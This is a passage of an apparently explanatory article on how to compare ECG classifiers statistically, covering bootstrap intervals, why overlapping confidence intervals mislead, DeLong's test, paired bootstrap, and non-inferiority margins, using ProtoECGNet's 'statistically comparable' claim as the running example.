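| All | 71 | 0.925 ± 0.008 | 0.925 ± 0.008 |
| Diagnoses | 44 | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.937 ± 0.008 |
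| Broad diagnostic groups | 5 | 0.921 ± 0.006 | 0.928 ± 0.006 |
| Waveform shapes | 19 | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.896 ± 0.012 |
| Rhythms | 12 | 0.953 ± 0.011 | 0.957 ± 0.015 |

The five broad groups have the smallest margins because each contains many positives. The shapes and rhythms have larger margins than the full set, which includes the same rare labels, because they average over fewer labels. An error of 0.2 on one label shifts a 19-label average by 0.011 but a 71-label average by only 0.003, and errors in different labels partly cancel out. The margin also depends on the network, since on waveform shapes the two networks score almost the same on the same recordings, but one margin is nearly twice the other.

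The margin of ±0.008 is half the ±0.016 that the formula gives for ProtoECGNet's macro average. The formula may overstate the uncertainty for rare labels that a network ranks consistently. But redrawing understates it, particularly for the two labels with a single positive, which account for about a fifth of the variance in the formula's estimate. Strodthoff and colleagues found that redrawing only marginally changed the intervals for another measure, Fmax. But Fmax measures how well a network assigns labels to each recording, so rare labels have little influence on it, and redrawing could still have a larger effect on the macro average.

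The published intervals may also be too narrow. Strodthoff and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals, but the example in their public code repository, *ecg ptbxl benchmarking*, takes the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives a 90% interval. If they used the same percentiles for the published results, a true 95% margin would be about ±0.0095.

### Variation between training runs

Researchers measure how much the score depends on chance by repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the recordings. They report the mean score and the standard deviation across runs, which is the typical distance of one run from the mean.

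Sethi and colleagues report a single score for each network, so their results don't show how much ProtoECGNet varies between runs. Berger and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Across 18 untrained ResNet-18 backbones with different random weights, they found that macro-AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.01 on waveform shapes and 0.03 on rhythms. These figures also include the effects of different sampling rates, filters and ways of scaling the signal, and training might reduce the variation. Still, a standard deviation of 0.01 would be almost as large as the 0.0118 gap in macro-AUROC between ProtoECGNet and the best black box.

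When researchers average several runs on the same test set, the two kinds of uncertainty combine roughly as follows:

total variance = variance due to patients + (variance between runs / number of runs)

The table gives the 95% margin for the mean score. The calculation uses an assumed standard error of 0.004 due to variation between patients, which corresponds to the benchmark's ±0.008, and two invented values for the standard deviation between runs.

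| Standard deviation between runs | One run | Five runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | ±0.009 | ±0.008 | ±0.008 |
| 0.010 | ±0.021 | ±0.012 | ±0.009 |

If training varies a lot, five runs are much better than one. But every trained version is tested on the same patients, so only a larger test set can bring the margin below about ±0.008.

### ProtoSSL's narrow intervals

Some published intervals are much narrower than this limit. Song and colleagues trained each network five times and report a mean macro-AUROC of 0.900 for a prototype network trained on PTB-XL from random weights, with a bootstrapped 95% interval of 0.899 to 0.902. The interval for a black box with the same backbone is 0.920 to 0.923, so both are 0.003 wide. ProtoECGNet's interval on the same test fold is 0.0128 wide, over four times as much, even though it is for the weighted average, which should be less uncertain.

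These intervals are too narrow to include the full uncertainty about patients. The benchmark's intervals for the same average on the same fold are about 0.016 wide. The difference is even larger on EchoNext, where Song and colleagues report intervals about 0.002 wide, while Berger and colleagues found intervals more than 0.02 wide by resampling the test set.

The spread between the five training runs is a possible explanation, and on PTB-XL it would imply a believable standard deviation of about 0.002 between runs. But the audio results in the same paper count against it. Song and colleagues averaged accuracy over tests on each of the ten parts of UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short city sounds. A pretrained prototype network scored 0.820, with an interval from 0.819 to 0.820. Even if all ten parts were equally difficult, chance would cause a standard error of about 0.013 in each part's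 accuracy and 0.004 in the average. Resampling either the sounds or the ten results should therefore give a margin of around ±0.008.

More likely, the intervals describe the mean of many bootstrap scores instead of their spread. The mean of 100 scores, one from each resample, varies only a tenth as much as a single score, which would account for the tenfold difference on EchoNext. Drawing more resamples narrows such an interval even without new patients or training runs, so it measures the precision of the calculation rather than the uncertainty of the result.

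If so, the intervals cannot show that one network is better than another. The mean scores are still useful, since averaging five runs removes much of the luck in training. Song and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could rerun the networks and separately publish the spread across patients and across training runs.

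## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not settle the comparison

Sethi and colleagues call ProtoECGNet's performance statistically comparable to a black box's because the two networks' 95% confidence intervals overlap. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference itself excludes zero. Many researchers mistakenly take an overlap to mean that two results don't differ.

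In another of Sethi and colleagues' comparisons, their prototype network with short sliding windows had a weighted AUROC of 0.8605 (0.8526 to 0.8684) without the contrastive term and 0.8743 (0.8666 to 0.8819) with it. The intervals overlap from 0.8666 to 0.8684, but the 95% interval for the gain of 0.0138 would exclude zero (0.0028 to 0.0248) even if chance affected the two scores independently.

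### The overlap rule and the standard error of a difference

Suppose two networks score A₁ and A₂, with A₁ the higher, and their standard errors are SE₁ and SE₂. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so the two intervals are separate only if

A₁ − A₂ > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

The difference is significant if

A₁ − A₂ > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two scores. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores would rise and fall together if researchers repeated the test on many samples of patients.

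If the two networks' scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Standard errors of 3 and 4 therefore give 5, but the overlap rule adds them to get 7. Radean, in *The Significance of Differences Interval*, shows that the overlap rule and the significance test agree only when r is −1, which would mean that one network's score always falls when the other's rises. For any other value of r, two scores can differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

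Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared checking whether confidence intervals overlap with the standard significance test for independent estimates. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is also significant under the standard test. If they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using overlap for formal testing unless the analyst knows its weaknesses and lacks the information for a better test.

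The table shows how much the rule misses when both intervals are equally wide. A margin is half the width of one interval, so the intervals are separate only if the scores are at least two margins apart. The last column assumes a real difference large enough for the standard test to detect 80% of the time.

| r | Gap needed for significance | False alarms under the overlap rule | Chance that the overlap rule detects the difference |
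|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 margins | 1 in 180 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 margin | 1 in 11,000 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 margins | Fewer than 1 in a billion | 0.03% |

The 0.56% false-alarm rate in the first row comes from *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010). The standard test has a rate of 5%. The other rows extend the calculation to correlated scores.

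Statisticians call the overlap rule conservative because it rarely indicates a difference that isn't there. This is useful for testing a claim that a new network is better. But the rule favors a claim that the network is just as good, because it can miss almost every real loss of accuracy.

The mistake is common. Radean reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the overlap rule. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists the mistake among common misreadings.

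*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for judging a difference from a graph of two intervals. If the averages are independent, the difference is significant at the 5% level when the intervals overlap by no more than about half a margin of error. Researchers can also draw narrower intervals, so that checking for overlap gives the same result as the standard test. Maghsoodloo and Huang calculate that these should be 83.4% intervals when the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors. By Radean's more general formula, estimates with a correlation of 0.8 would need intervals of only about 46%. Since the right width depends on this correlation, which readers usually don't know, it is simpler to publish an interval for the difference.

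### Why scores on the same patients are correlated

Two ECG networks tested on the same recordings usually do poorly on many of the same patients. Both may easily detect a large, recent heart attack but misclassify a small, old one or a noisy recording. If the test set happens to contain many easy cases, both AUROCs will be too high, so r is usually positive. Subtracting one AUROC from the other cancels much of this shared error.

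r would be negative only if one network tended to do well on the samples of patients where the other did badly. This is possible if they rely on very different signs of disease, but unlikely when both learned from the same recordings and diagnoses. Two networks with the same backbone are likely to have a higher r than two unrelated designs.

If the networks were tested on different patients, r would be close to zero. Bootstrapping each network separately and subtracting the results of unrelated resamples also brings r close to zero, even when the patients are the same, so the interval for the difference is usually too wide.

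### DeLong's test for one diagnosis

DeLong's test (1988) is the usual way to compare two AUROCs for a single diagnosis on the same patients. It requires both networks' scores for every recording.

1. For each recording with the diagnosis, find the share of recordings without it that score lower, counting ties as half. Do this for both networks and subtract one share from the other.
2. For each recording without the diagnosis, find the share of recordings with it that score higher. Again, do this for both networks and subtract.
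3. Average the differences from step 1. This gives the difference in AUROC, and the differences from step 2 have the same average.
4. Calculate the standard error, √(V₁/k + V₀/n), where V₁ is the sample variance of the differences for the k recordings with the diagnosis and V₀ is that for the n recordings without it.
5. Divide the difference in AUROC by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

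The six invented patients from the explanation of AUROC can illustrate the arithmetic. The two networks give the same score to every patient except B, who gets 0.6 from the first and 0.75 from the second.

| Patient | Heart attack? | Share ranked correctly, first network | Share ranked correctly, second network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
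| C | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| E | no | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| F | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The AUROC rises from 0.72 to 0.83, a difference of 0.11. The standard error of this difference is 0.157, so the result in step 5 is 0.71, far from significant. Treating the two scores as independent rather than paired would double the standard error to 0.314. Four of the six patients have a difference of zero, and the pairing removes their influence on the individual scores. The implied correlation between the two scores (r) is 0.77.

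Six patients are too few for a real test, because step 5 assumes the difference roughly follows a bell curve. The sample variance in step 4 is undefined for a label with only one positive recording, which rules out two of PTB-XL's 71 labels. The ordinary version of the test also assumes every recording comes from a different patient.

### The paired bootstrap for an average

DeLong's test doesn't directly apply to a macro or weighted average over many labels. The paired bootstrap works for any average. It follows the steps of the ordinary bootstrap, with two changes:

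1. Use each resample of patients for both networks, and subtract one network's average AUROC from the other's.
2. Take the middle 95% of these differences, instead of the middle 95% of one network's scores, as the interval.

Researchers don't have to estimate r, because each subtraction uses the same patients for both networks. Rare labels are still a problem when a resample has no positives, so researchers need to choose how to handle this before they see the results.

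### Paired comparisons in two ECG studies

*I-GraphECG* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test an interpretable model that has no prototypes. The model reduces a patient's typical heartbeat to 47 numbers, such as conduction delays, that control a simplified simulation of the heart. A classifier uses these numbers and measurements derived from them to sort ECGs into four groups: normal, heart attack, ST and T wave changes, and conduction disturbance. The test set was 1,594 recordings from PTB-XL's tenth fold, each belonging to only one of the groups.

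Zhao and colleagues compared versions of the classifier that use 71 and 31 measurements. They also tested models that use fewer of the 12 leads. The table gives macro-AUROCs with 95% intervals, and the last column gives the value of r implied by the interval widths.

| Comparison | First model | Second model | Paired difference | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 measurements or 31 | 0.901 (0.887 to 0.915) | 0.894 (0.879 to 0.908) | 0.0076 (0.0026 to 0.0128) | 0.94 |
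| 12 leads or leads II, V1 and V5 | 0.901 (0.887 to 0.915) | 0.887 (0.871 to 0.902) | 0.0143 (0.0056 to 0.0231) | 0.83 |
| 12 leads or leads I, V1 and V4 | 0.901 (0.887 to 0.915) | 0.878 (0.862 to 0.893) | 0.0233 (0.0140 to 0.0324) | 0.81 |
| Leads II, V1 and V5 or leads I, V1 and V4 | 0.887 (0.871 to 0.902) | 0.878 (0.862 to 0.893) | 0.0090 (−0.0012 to 0.0198) | 0.77 |

The separate intervals overlap in all four rows, but the paired difference is significant in the first three. The difference in the first row is significant even though each model's score lies inside the other's interval. The correlation is highest in that row, probably because both versions take their measurements from the same trained model.

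Zhao and colleagues made 15 comparisons between six sets of measurements. Because making many comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large if the models were equal) from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 15 comparisons and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must usually be below 0.0033, the second smallest below 0.0067, and so on. Only the 31-measurement set differed significantly from the others.

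None of the 15 comparisons involves a black box. The better of the two black-box baselines, a residual network, scored 0.9241, which is 0.0227 above the 71-measurement version. If the residual network's confidence interval is about as wide as the interpretable model's, this gap is significant even if r is 0.

The arrhythmia study by Wang and colleagues also used paired resampling, and counted a difference as significant if the bootstrap interval for that difference excluded zero. They compared networks that read a single 30-second ECG window with networks that read up to 60 consecutive windows. On Icentia11k, a collection of long recordings from 11,000 patients, the macro-AUROC rose from 0.970 with one window to 0.980 with 30 windows.

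On the Long-Term AF Database, a collection of day-long recordings, the best network read ten windows and scored 0.9684. Wang and colleagues call a network that read 20 windows and scored 0.9664 "statistically equivalent" because the difference was not significant. But this test set has only about 17 patients, so a significance test could easily miss a real difference. Zhao and colleagues are more careful about the last row of their table. They say they could not distinguish the two sets of leads with their sample size, and note that this is a weaker claim than equivalence.

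The intervals in the arrhythmia study may also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues say they resampled patients, but several of their margins on Icentia11k are only ±0.0001, from about 1,100 test patients. Such narrow margins look more like the result of resampling individual windows. If the intervals for the paired differences have the same problem, some of the smaller differences may not be significant.

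### What ProtoECGNet's gaps could mean

Sethi and colleagues did not publish a paired interval or both networks' scores for each recording. The intervals below are therefore illustrations, calculated from the separate intervals and two assumed values of the correlation r. An r of 0.8 is reasonable given the range of 0.77 to 0.94 in I-GraphECG, but the true correlation could differ.

The weighted AUROC has published intervals. For the macro-AUROC, the table uses three possible margins and assumes that each applies equally to both networks. The smallest is the margin in the PTB-XL benchmark. The second adjusts that margin in case the benchmark reports 90% intervals instead of 95% intervals, and the largest comes from Hanley and McNeil's formula. A positive number is a loss for ProtoECGNet.

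| Average | Margin for each network | Loss | 95% interval if r is 0 | 95% interval if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | about ±0.0065 (published) | 0.0015 | −0.0078 to 0.0108 | −0.0027 to 0.0057 |
| Macro | ±0.008 (assumed) | 0.0118 | 0.0005 to 0.0231 | 0.0067 to 0.0169 |
| Macro | ±0.0095 (assumed) | 0.0118 | −0.0016 to 0.0252 | 0.0058 to 0.0178 |
| Macro | ±0.016 (assumed) | 0.0118 | −0.0108 to 0.0344 | 0.0017 to 0.0219 |

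The weighted loss is not significant in either case, and would be only if r exceeded about 0.975. So Sethi and colleagues are probably right that the weighted averages don't differ significantly, although the overlapping intervals don't prove it. With an r of 0.8, the data would be compatible with anything from a gain of 0.0027 to a loss of 0.0057. Whether that makes the networks comparable depends on how large a loss is acceptable.

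The macro-AUROC, which Sethi and colleagues chose as their main measure, is less favorable to ProtoECGNet. With a margin of ±0.008, the black box's interval would run from 0.917 to 0.933 and ProtoECGNet's from 0.905 to 0.921. These intervals overlap, but ProtoECGNet's loss is significant even if r is 0. If r is 0.8, the loss is significant for all three margins.

The macro-AUROC may have a lower r than the weighted average, because most of its uncertainty comes from labels with very few positives, and two networks can rank the same few recordings very differently. With the largest margin, the loss is significant only if r is above 0.73, so a significant loss is likely but not certain.

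One matched comparison can be judged without any assumption about r. Among the 1D networks for all 71 labels, the prototype network's weighted AUROC is 0.0224 lower than the black box's. This loss is significant even by the overlap rule, because the prototype network's interval ends at 0.8930 and the black box's starts at 0.9012.

Pairing does not cancel random variation in training, which affects each network separately. If ProtoECGNet's and the black box's macro-AUROCs each varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, the interval in the second row of the table (r = 0.8) would widen to −0.0030 to 0.0266, which includes zero. In I-GraphECG, the performance gap between using 71 and 31 measurements was 0.0076 in the main training run but averaged 0.0055 over five runs.

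A paired bootstrap would replace the assumed margins and correlations for ProtoECGNet with measured ones, and it needs only the two trained networks and the test fold. Repeating the training several times would take longer, but would show whether the drop in diagnostic accuracy comes from the design or from chance variation in a single run.

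## What "statistically comparable" should mean

Even if Sethi and colleagues had run a proper paired test and found no significant difference between ProtoECGNet and the black box, this would not show that the two networks perform equally well. As Altman and Bland (1995) explain in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a non-significant result usually means only that researchers lack evidence of a difference.

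Their example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result if one treatment really was better by the amount they considered worthwhile. They concluded the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

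On PTB-XL's full test fold, the 1D prototype network's weighted AUROC is 0.0224 below the black box's. This difference is significant even by the strict overlap rule, which requires that the two confidence intervals not overlap. If Sethi and colleagues had tested on only a tenth of the recordings and obtained the same scores, each interval would have been about three times as wide. The black box's would have run from about 0.887 to 0.929 and the prototype network's from about 0.862 to 0.909. Because these intervals overlap, the networks would have counted as "statistically comparable" under the same rule, even though the difference between their scores was unchanged.

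### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To support a claim of comparable accuracy, researchers have to assume that the new network is unacceptably worse until the data rule this out. A small test set then makes the claim harder to support instead of easier.

Let L be the true loss, the baseline's AUROC minus the prototype network's. Let M be the margin, the largest loss the researchers declare acceptable before they see the results. The null hypothesis, H₀, is the assumption they try to reject.

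| Claim | H₀ | What the data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority | L ≥ M | L < M |
| Equivalence | L ≤ −M or L ≥ M | −M < L < M |

The standard procedure for equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST, which drug researchers have used since the 1980s to compare generic medicines with the originals. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, adapt it to AUROCs from repeated training runs. For two trained networks and a large test set, it works like this:

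1. Declare M.
2. Calculate the observed loss and its standard error from the paired results.
3. Divide (M − observed loss) by the standard error. A result above 1.96 rules out a loss of M or more.
4. Divide (M + observed loss) by the standard error. A result above 1.96 rules out a gain of M or more.

Non-inferiority requires only step 3 to succeed, while equivalence requires both tests to succeed.

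The 95% interval for the paired difference gives the same answers without further calculation. The prototype network is non-inferior if the interval's upper limit, the largest plausible loss, is below M. It is equivalent if the whole interval lies between −M and M. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still a draft, uses this rule, which limits the risk of a false claim to 2.5%. Some researchers accept a 5% risk in each test, so they use 1.645 instead of 1.96 and a 90% interval. They need to choose the risk level in advance too, because it can change the conclusion.

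A claim of retained accuracy is normally a non-inferiority claim. Sethi and colleagues write that prototype learning works "without sacrificing performance", and nobody would object if the prototype network were more accurate. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, recommend non-inferiority tests when a new model has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure, such as being easier to interpret. Equivalence tests suit generic drugs better, since absorbing too much or too little of a drug could harm a patient.

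Proving non-inferiority doesn't prove equivalence. If the interval ran from a gain of 0.015 to a loss of 0.002, a prototype network would be shown to be non-inferior with a margin of 0.01, but not equivalent, because it might be better by more than the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, therefore reports non-inferiority as such and never treats it as equivalence.

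### ProtoECGNet at three margins

The table applies these rules to the intervals for ProtoECGNet's loss against the best black box. The intervals depend on r, the correlation between the two networks' scores, which Sethi and colleagues did not report. The macro intervals also depend on an assumed margin of error for each network's score.

| Average | Assumptions | 95% interval for the loss | M = 0.01 | M = 0.02 | M = 0.05 |
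|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | r = 0 | −0.0078 to 0.0108 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Weighted | r = 0.5 | −0.0051 to 0.0081 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weighted | r = 0.8 | −0.0027 to 0.0057 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Macro | ±0.0095, r = 0 | −0.0016 to 0.0252 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Macro | ±0.0095, r = 0.8 | 0.0058 to 0.0178 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Macro | ±0.016, r = 0.8 | 0.0017 to 0.0219 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

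With a margin of 0.01, ProtoECGNet's weighted AUROC is non-inferior if r is above about 0.17. Two networks trained on the same recordings very probably have a higher r than that, so the result is likely to pass. Even if r were 0, it would pass with a 90% interval, whose upper limit would be 0.0093.

The macro-AUROC fails at the 0.01 margin under any assumption about r, because the observed loss of 0.0118 is larger than the margin. This failure doesn't prove that the true loss exceeds 0.01, because all three macro intervals include values below 0.01.

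The fifth row shows that a network can be both significantly worse and non-inferior. The interval excludes zero, so ProtoECGNet is less accurate on this average, but it also excludes a loss of 0.02 or more. Both results can hold because the significance test checks for any loss, while the non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is too large. With enough test patients, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments on language models, in which more than 11,000 paired trials could detect effects far too small to matter.

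### Justifying a margin

At a margin of 0.05, ProtoECGNet passes on both averages under every assumption in the table. Whether this is reassuring depends on how a loss of 0.05 would affect patients.

AUROC doesn't count missed cases, but with some assumptions it can be used to estimate the share of cases a model misses. Suppose a black box has an AUROC of 0.925 for one condition, and a hospital sets the cut-off so that 10% of patients without the condition are wrongly flagged. Suppose also that the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width.

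| Loss of AUROC | Missed cases per 1,000 patients with the condition | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 240 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 255 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 284 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 365 | 140 |
| 0.10 | 484 | 259 |

With a margin of 0.05, a network could miss up to 140 more cases per 1,000 and still count as comparable. That may be tolerable for a slightly irregular heartbeat, but hardly for complete heart block. The acceptable margin also depends on whether a cardiologist reads every ECG or only those the network flags.

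If the hospital has already chosen a cut-off, it can set the margin directly in missed cases. Hong and colleagues' method tests non-inferiority for measures such as the share of sick patients detected, and accounts for patients who contribute several recordings.

A network can fail on a rare condition and hardly lower its average, so a margin for the average does little to guard against failure on any one condition. Researchers therefore need separate margins for the dangerous conditions too.

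Drug regulators have more experience with these decisions than machine-learning researchers do. The European Medicines Agency's draft is about clinical trials, but much of its reasoning applies to diagnostic software too. Under the draft, researchers should explain why a loss as large as the margin would be clinically acceptable, citing earlier trials and the views of experts or patients. Showing that the new treatment keeps a certain fraction of the old one's benefit is not enough. For example, a black box with an AUROC of 0.925 is 0.425 better than guessing. A network that lost 0.05 would keep 88% of that advantage but still miss 140 more patients per 1,000.

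The agency also rejects a margin chosen only because a trial of feasible size can meet it, a choice that often tempts machine-learning researchers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* fixes a margin of two percentage points of accuracy in advance and notes that this is the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show. It recommends a smaller margin where wrong actions have especially serious consequences, but that would require more test cases.

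The agency also bars researchers from using an expected advantage elsewhere, such as convenience, to justify a larger margin at the planning stage. They can plan to demonstrate the advantage separately, and regulators can then weigh it against a modest loss. By this standard, a prototype network's better explanations would not justify a margin of 0.05 in advance. Researchers would first have to show that the explanations help doctors or patients.

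Published diagnostic studies sometimes use generous margins. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, which compared an AI system with radiologists, set a margin of 10% for the AUROC in its statistical plan. If that means 0.10, the same margin in the ECG example above would allow missed cases to more than double. Human readers are expensive and differ from each other, so reader studies have trouble meeting a strict margin. A comparison of two networks on the same thousands of recordings doesn't have these problems, so it should be held to a stricter margin.

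### Choosing the margin after the results

In the table of verdicts, ProtoECGNet's macro result fails at a margin of 0.01 and can pass at 0.02. Anyone who chooses between these margins now knows which one gives the more favorable verdict. The European Medicines Agency warns that when a trial fails to show that a drug is superior, switching to a non-inferiority claim is rarely acceptable, partly because the results can influence the choice of margin.

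When a comparison is already finished, it is better to report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, than to pick a margin and declare that the results meet it. With 95% intervals and an r of 0.8, the tightest margin would be 0.0057 for ProtoECGNet's weighted AUROC and between 0.018 and 0.022 for its macro-AUROC. Readers can compare these figures with the loss they would accept.

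This approach still lets researchers make some choices after seeing the scores. If they calculate the tightest margin for several averages and baselines and publish only the smallest, the result is as misleading as a margin chosen afterwards.

### Planning a test that can detect the loss

A team that plans a non-inferiority test needs enough patients to have a good chance of passing if the new network really is good enough. For an 80% chance, the standard error of the paired difference must be no larger than

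(M − L) / (1.96 + 0.84)

Here L is the true loss that the team expects. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance.

Suppose both networks have an AUROC of about 0.9 for one diagnosis, with no true loss and a margin of 0.01. The standard error of the difference must then be at most 0.01 / 2.80 = 0.0036. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, when negatives are plentiful, each network's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.21/√k, where k is the number of positive recordings. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 times as large, or 0.133/√k. Reaching 0.0036 therefore requires about 1,400 positive recordings.

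Showing non-inferiority within a margin of 0.01 takes about 1,400 positives if the prototype network has no true loss, but every disease in PTB-XL's test fold has fewer than 900. For a condition that affects 2% of patients, 1,400 positives would require a test set of about 70,000 recordings. A margin of 0.05 would need only about 55 positives, which helps explain why generous margins are popular. If the prototype network's true loss is 0.005, the gap between that loss and the 0.01 margin is half as large, so the team needs four times as many positives, or about 5,500. Showing equivalence instead of non-inferiority takes about a third more patients when the true loss is zero.

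The same arithmetic shows how little some studies can establish. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* had three readers and 98 cases, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20% in average AUROC. It was also meant to test non-inferiority. If the planning assumptions held and 20% means an absolute difference of 0.20, the 95% interval would extend about 0.14 to each side of the observed difference, so the study could not rule out a loss of 0.13 even if it observed no difference.

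A claim about a design, rather than one trained network, also requires enough training runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a study in which two training methods had macro-AUROCs within 0.006 of each other. With two runs per method, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed. Given how much the runs varied, they calculated that the test had only about a 3% chance of passing, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical. A team needs many test patients as well as many runs, because extra runs don't replace patients.

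Poor labels can make a loss of accuracy look smaller, even in a large test set. Suppose that 20% of the recordings labelled with a condition don't have it, and that these errors are unrelated to the networks' scores. Both AUROCs move towards 0.5, and a true loss of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04. Such errors make superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier, which is why the European Medicines Agency wants evidence that a trial could have detected a difference if there was one.

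Drug researchers can get this evidence by including a placebo group. The untrained backbone that Berger and colleagues recommend as a baseline could serve the same purpose for ECG networks.

### Testing many diagnoses

With 71 labels, chance will produce some misleading results, and the right precaution depends on the claim. If a team claims that its network is non-inferior on every label it tested, each label has to pass its own test, and no correction for multiple testing is needed because a single failure defeats the claim. Such a claim is hard to support, however. If each of the 13 most common PTB-XL labels had an independent 80% chance of passing, all 13 would pass only about 5% of the time.

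If the team instead lists only the labels that passed, it needs to correct for multiple tests. Suppose the true loss equals the margin on all 49 labels with at least ten positives, so none should pass. Each label still has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 71%. Dividing the 2.5% by 49 would keep this risk below 2.5%, but each label would then need a 99.9% interval that stays below the margin.

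Many diagnostic studies correct ordinary significance tests for multiple comparisons. *OTC-NET*, for example, which describes a network for diagnosing ovarian cancer, compares AUROCs with DeLong's test and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This is sensible for claims of improvement, because it makes significant differences harder to obtain. But if researchers treat every non-significant difference as proof of comparable accuracy, the correction makes their mistake worse, because more labels then count as "comparable".

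### The probability that the loss is acceptable

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that a prototype network is good enough, which a 95% confidence interval doesn't. It combines the data with a prior, which describes how likely each possible loss seemed beforehand. The result is a probability for any statement about the loss, such as "the loss is below 0.01".

With a flat prior, which treats all losses as equally likely, the calculation needs only the observed loss and its standard error. The probability that ProtoECGNet's loss of weighted AUROC is below 0.01 is 96% if r is 0 and more than 99.9% if r is 0.8. For macro-AUROC, the probability is between 28% and 36% if r is 0.8, depending on how uncertain each score is. This is more informative than "fails" because it shows that a macro loss below 0.01 is still quite possible.

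The prior can matter when the data are imprecise. Suppose a cardiologist expects a prototype layer to lower AUROC by about 0.02, give or take 0.01. If r is 0, this prior reduces the probability that the weighted loss is below 0.01 from 96% to 88%. Researchers should therefore report results for more than one prior. They still need a margin, and choosing it after seeing the scores is as misleading as in a non-inferiority test. Knopov and Shvai also point out that, unlike TOST, the Bayesian method doesn't fix in advance how often researchers will make a false claim.

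### What false claims of superiority imply

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, used Bayesian probabilities to check the opposite claim, that a new method is better than the old ones. Of the 347 papers they examined from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours in an image. More than 80% of the papers claimed their method was the best, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance.

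Christodoulou and colleagues had enough information from 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers to estimate the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Median lead of the best method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (overlap with the correct outline) |
| Papers where the probability of a false claim exceeded 5% | 86% | 53% |
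| Papers where it exceeded 30% | 58% | 25% |

An invented example shows how the classification estimate works. Methods A and B classify 500 images with accuracies of 80% and 79%, and both are right on 67% of them. A alone is right on 65 images and B alone on 60. Only these 125 images distinguish the methods, and a split of 65 to 60 could easily be due to chance. With a flat prior, the probability that B is at least as good as A is about 33%.

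Papers rarely report how often two methods are both right, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from five networks on 12 other medical imaging tasks. The median was 67%, the figure used in the example. Their main result also held with lower and higher values. They calculated that demonstrating a lead of 0.01 in accuracy would take at least eight times the typical 500 images.

A test set can also be too small to support a claim of comparable accuracy. In the invented example, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −3.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The data show neither that A is better nor that B is comparable, since B could be worse by more than five points.

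Christodoulou and colleagues did not study comparability claims, AUROC, or prototype networks specifically, so their 86% figure is not the share of comparability claims that are false. It also doesn't show that the competing methods were equally good, because even when a ranking may be due to chance, the true difference could still be large in either direction.

Reviewers also have to judge claims of superiority and claims of comparable accuracy differently. Requiring a significant difference would stop many of the weak claims of superiority in these papers. But if reviewers accept a non-significant difference as proof of comparable accuracy, a team can make that claim more easily by testing on fewer patients.

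### Four acceptable wordings

"Comparable" can mean either that researchers failed to find a difference or that they ruled out a large one. Four other wordings are more precise, and each should name the average and the baseline.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We found no significant difference." | A 95% interval for the paired difference that includes zero, published next to the claim |
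| "The data rule out a loss of more than X." | The same kind of interval, with X as its upper limit and no margin declared in advance |
| "The network is non-inferior, with a margin of M." | A clinically justified margin declared before testing, and an interval whose upper limit is below M |
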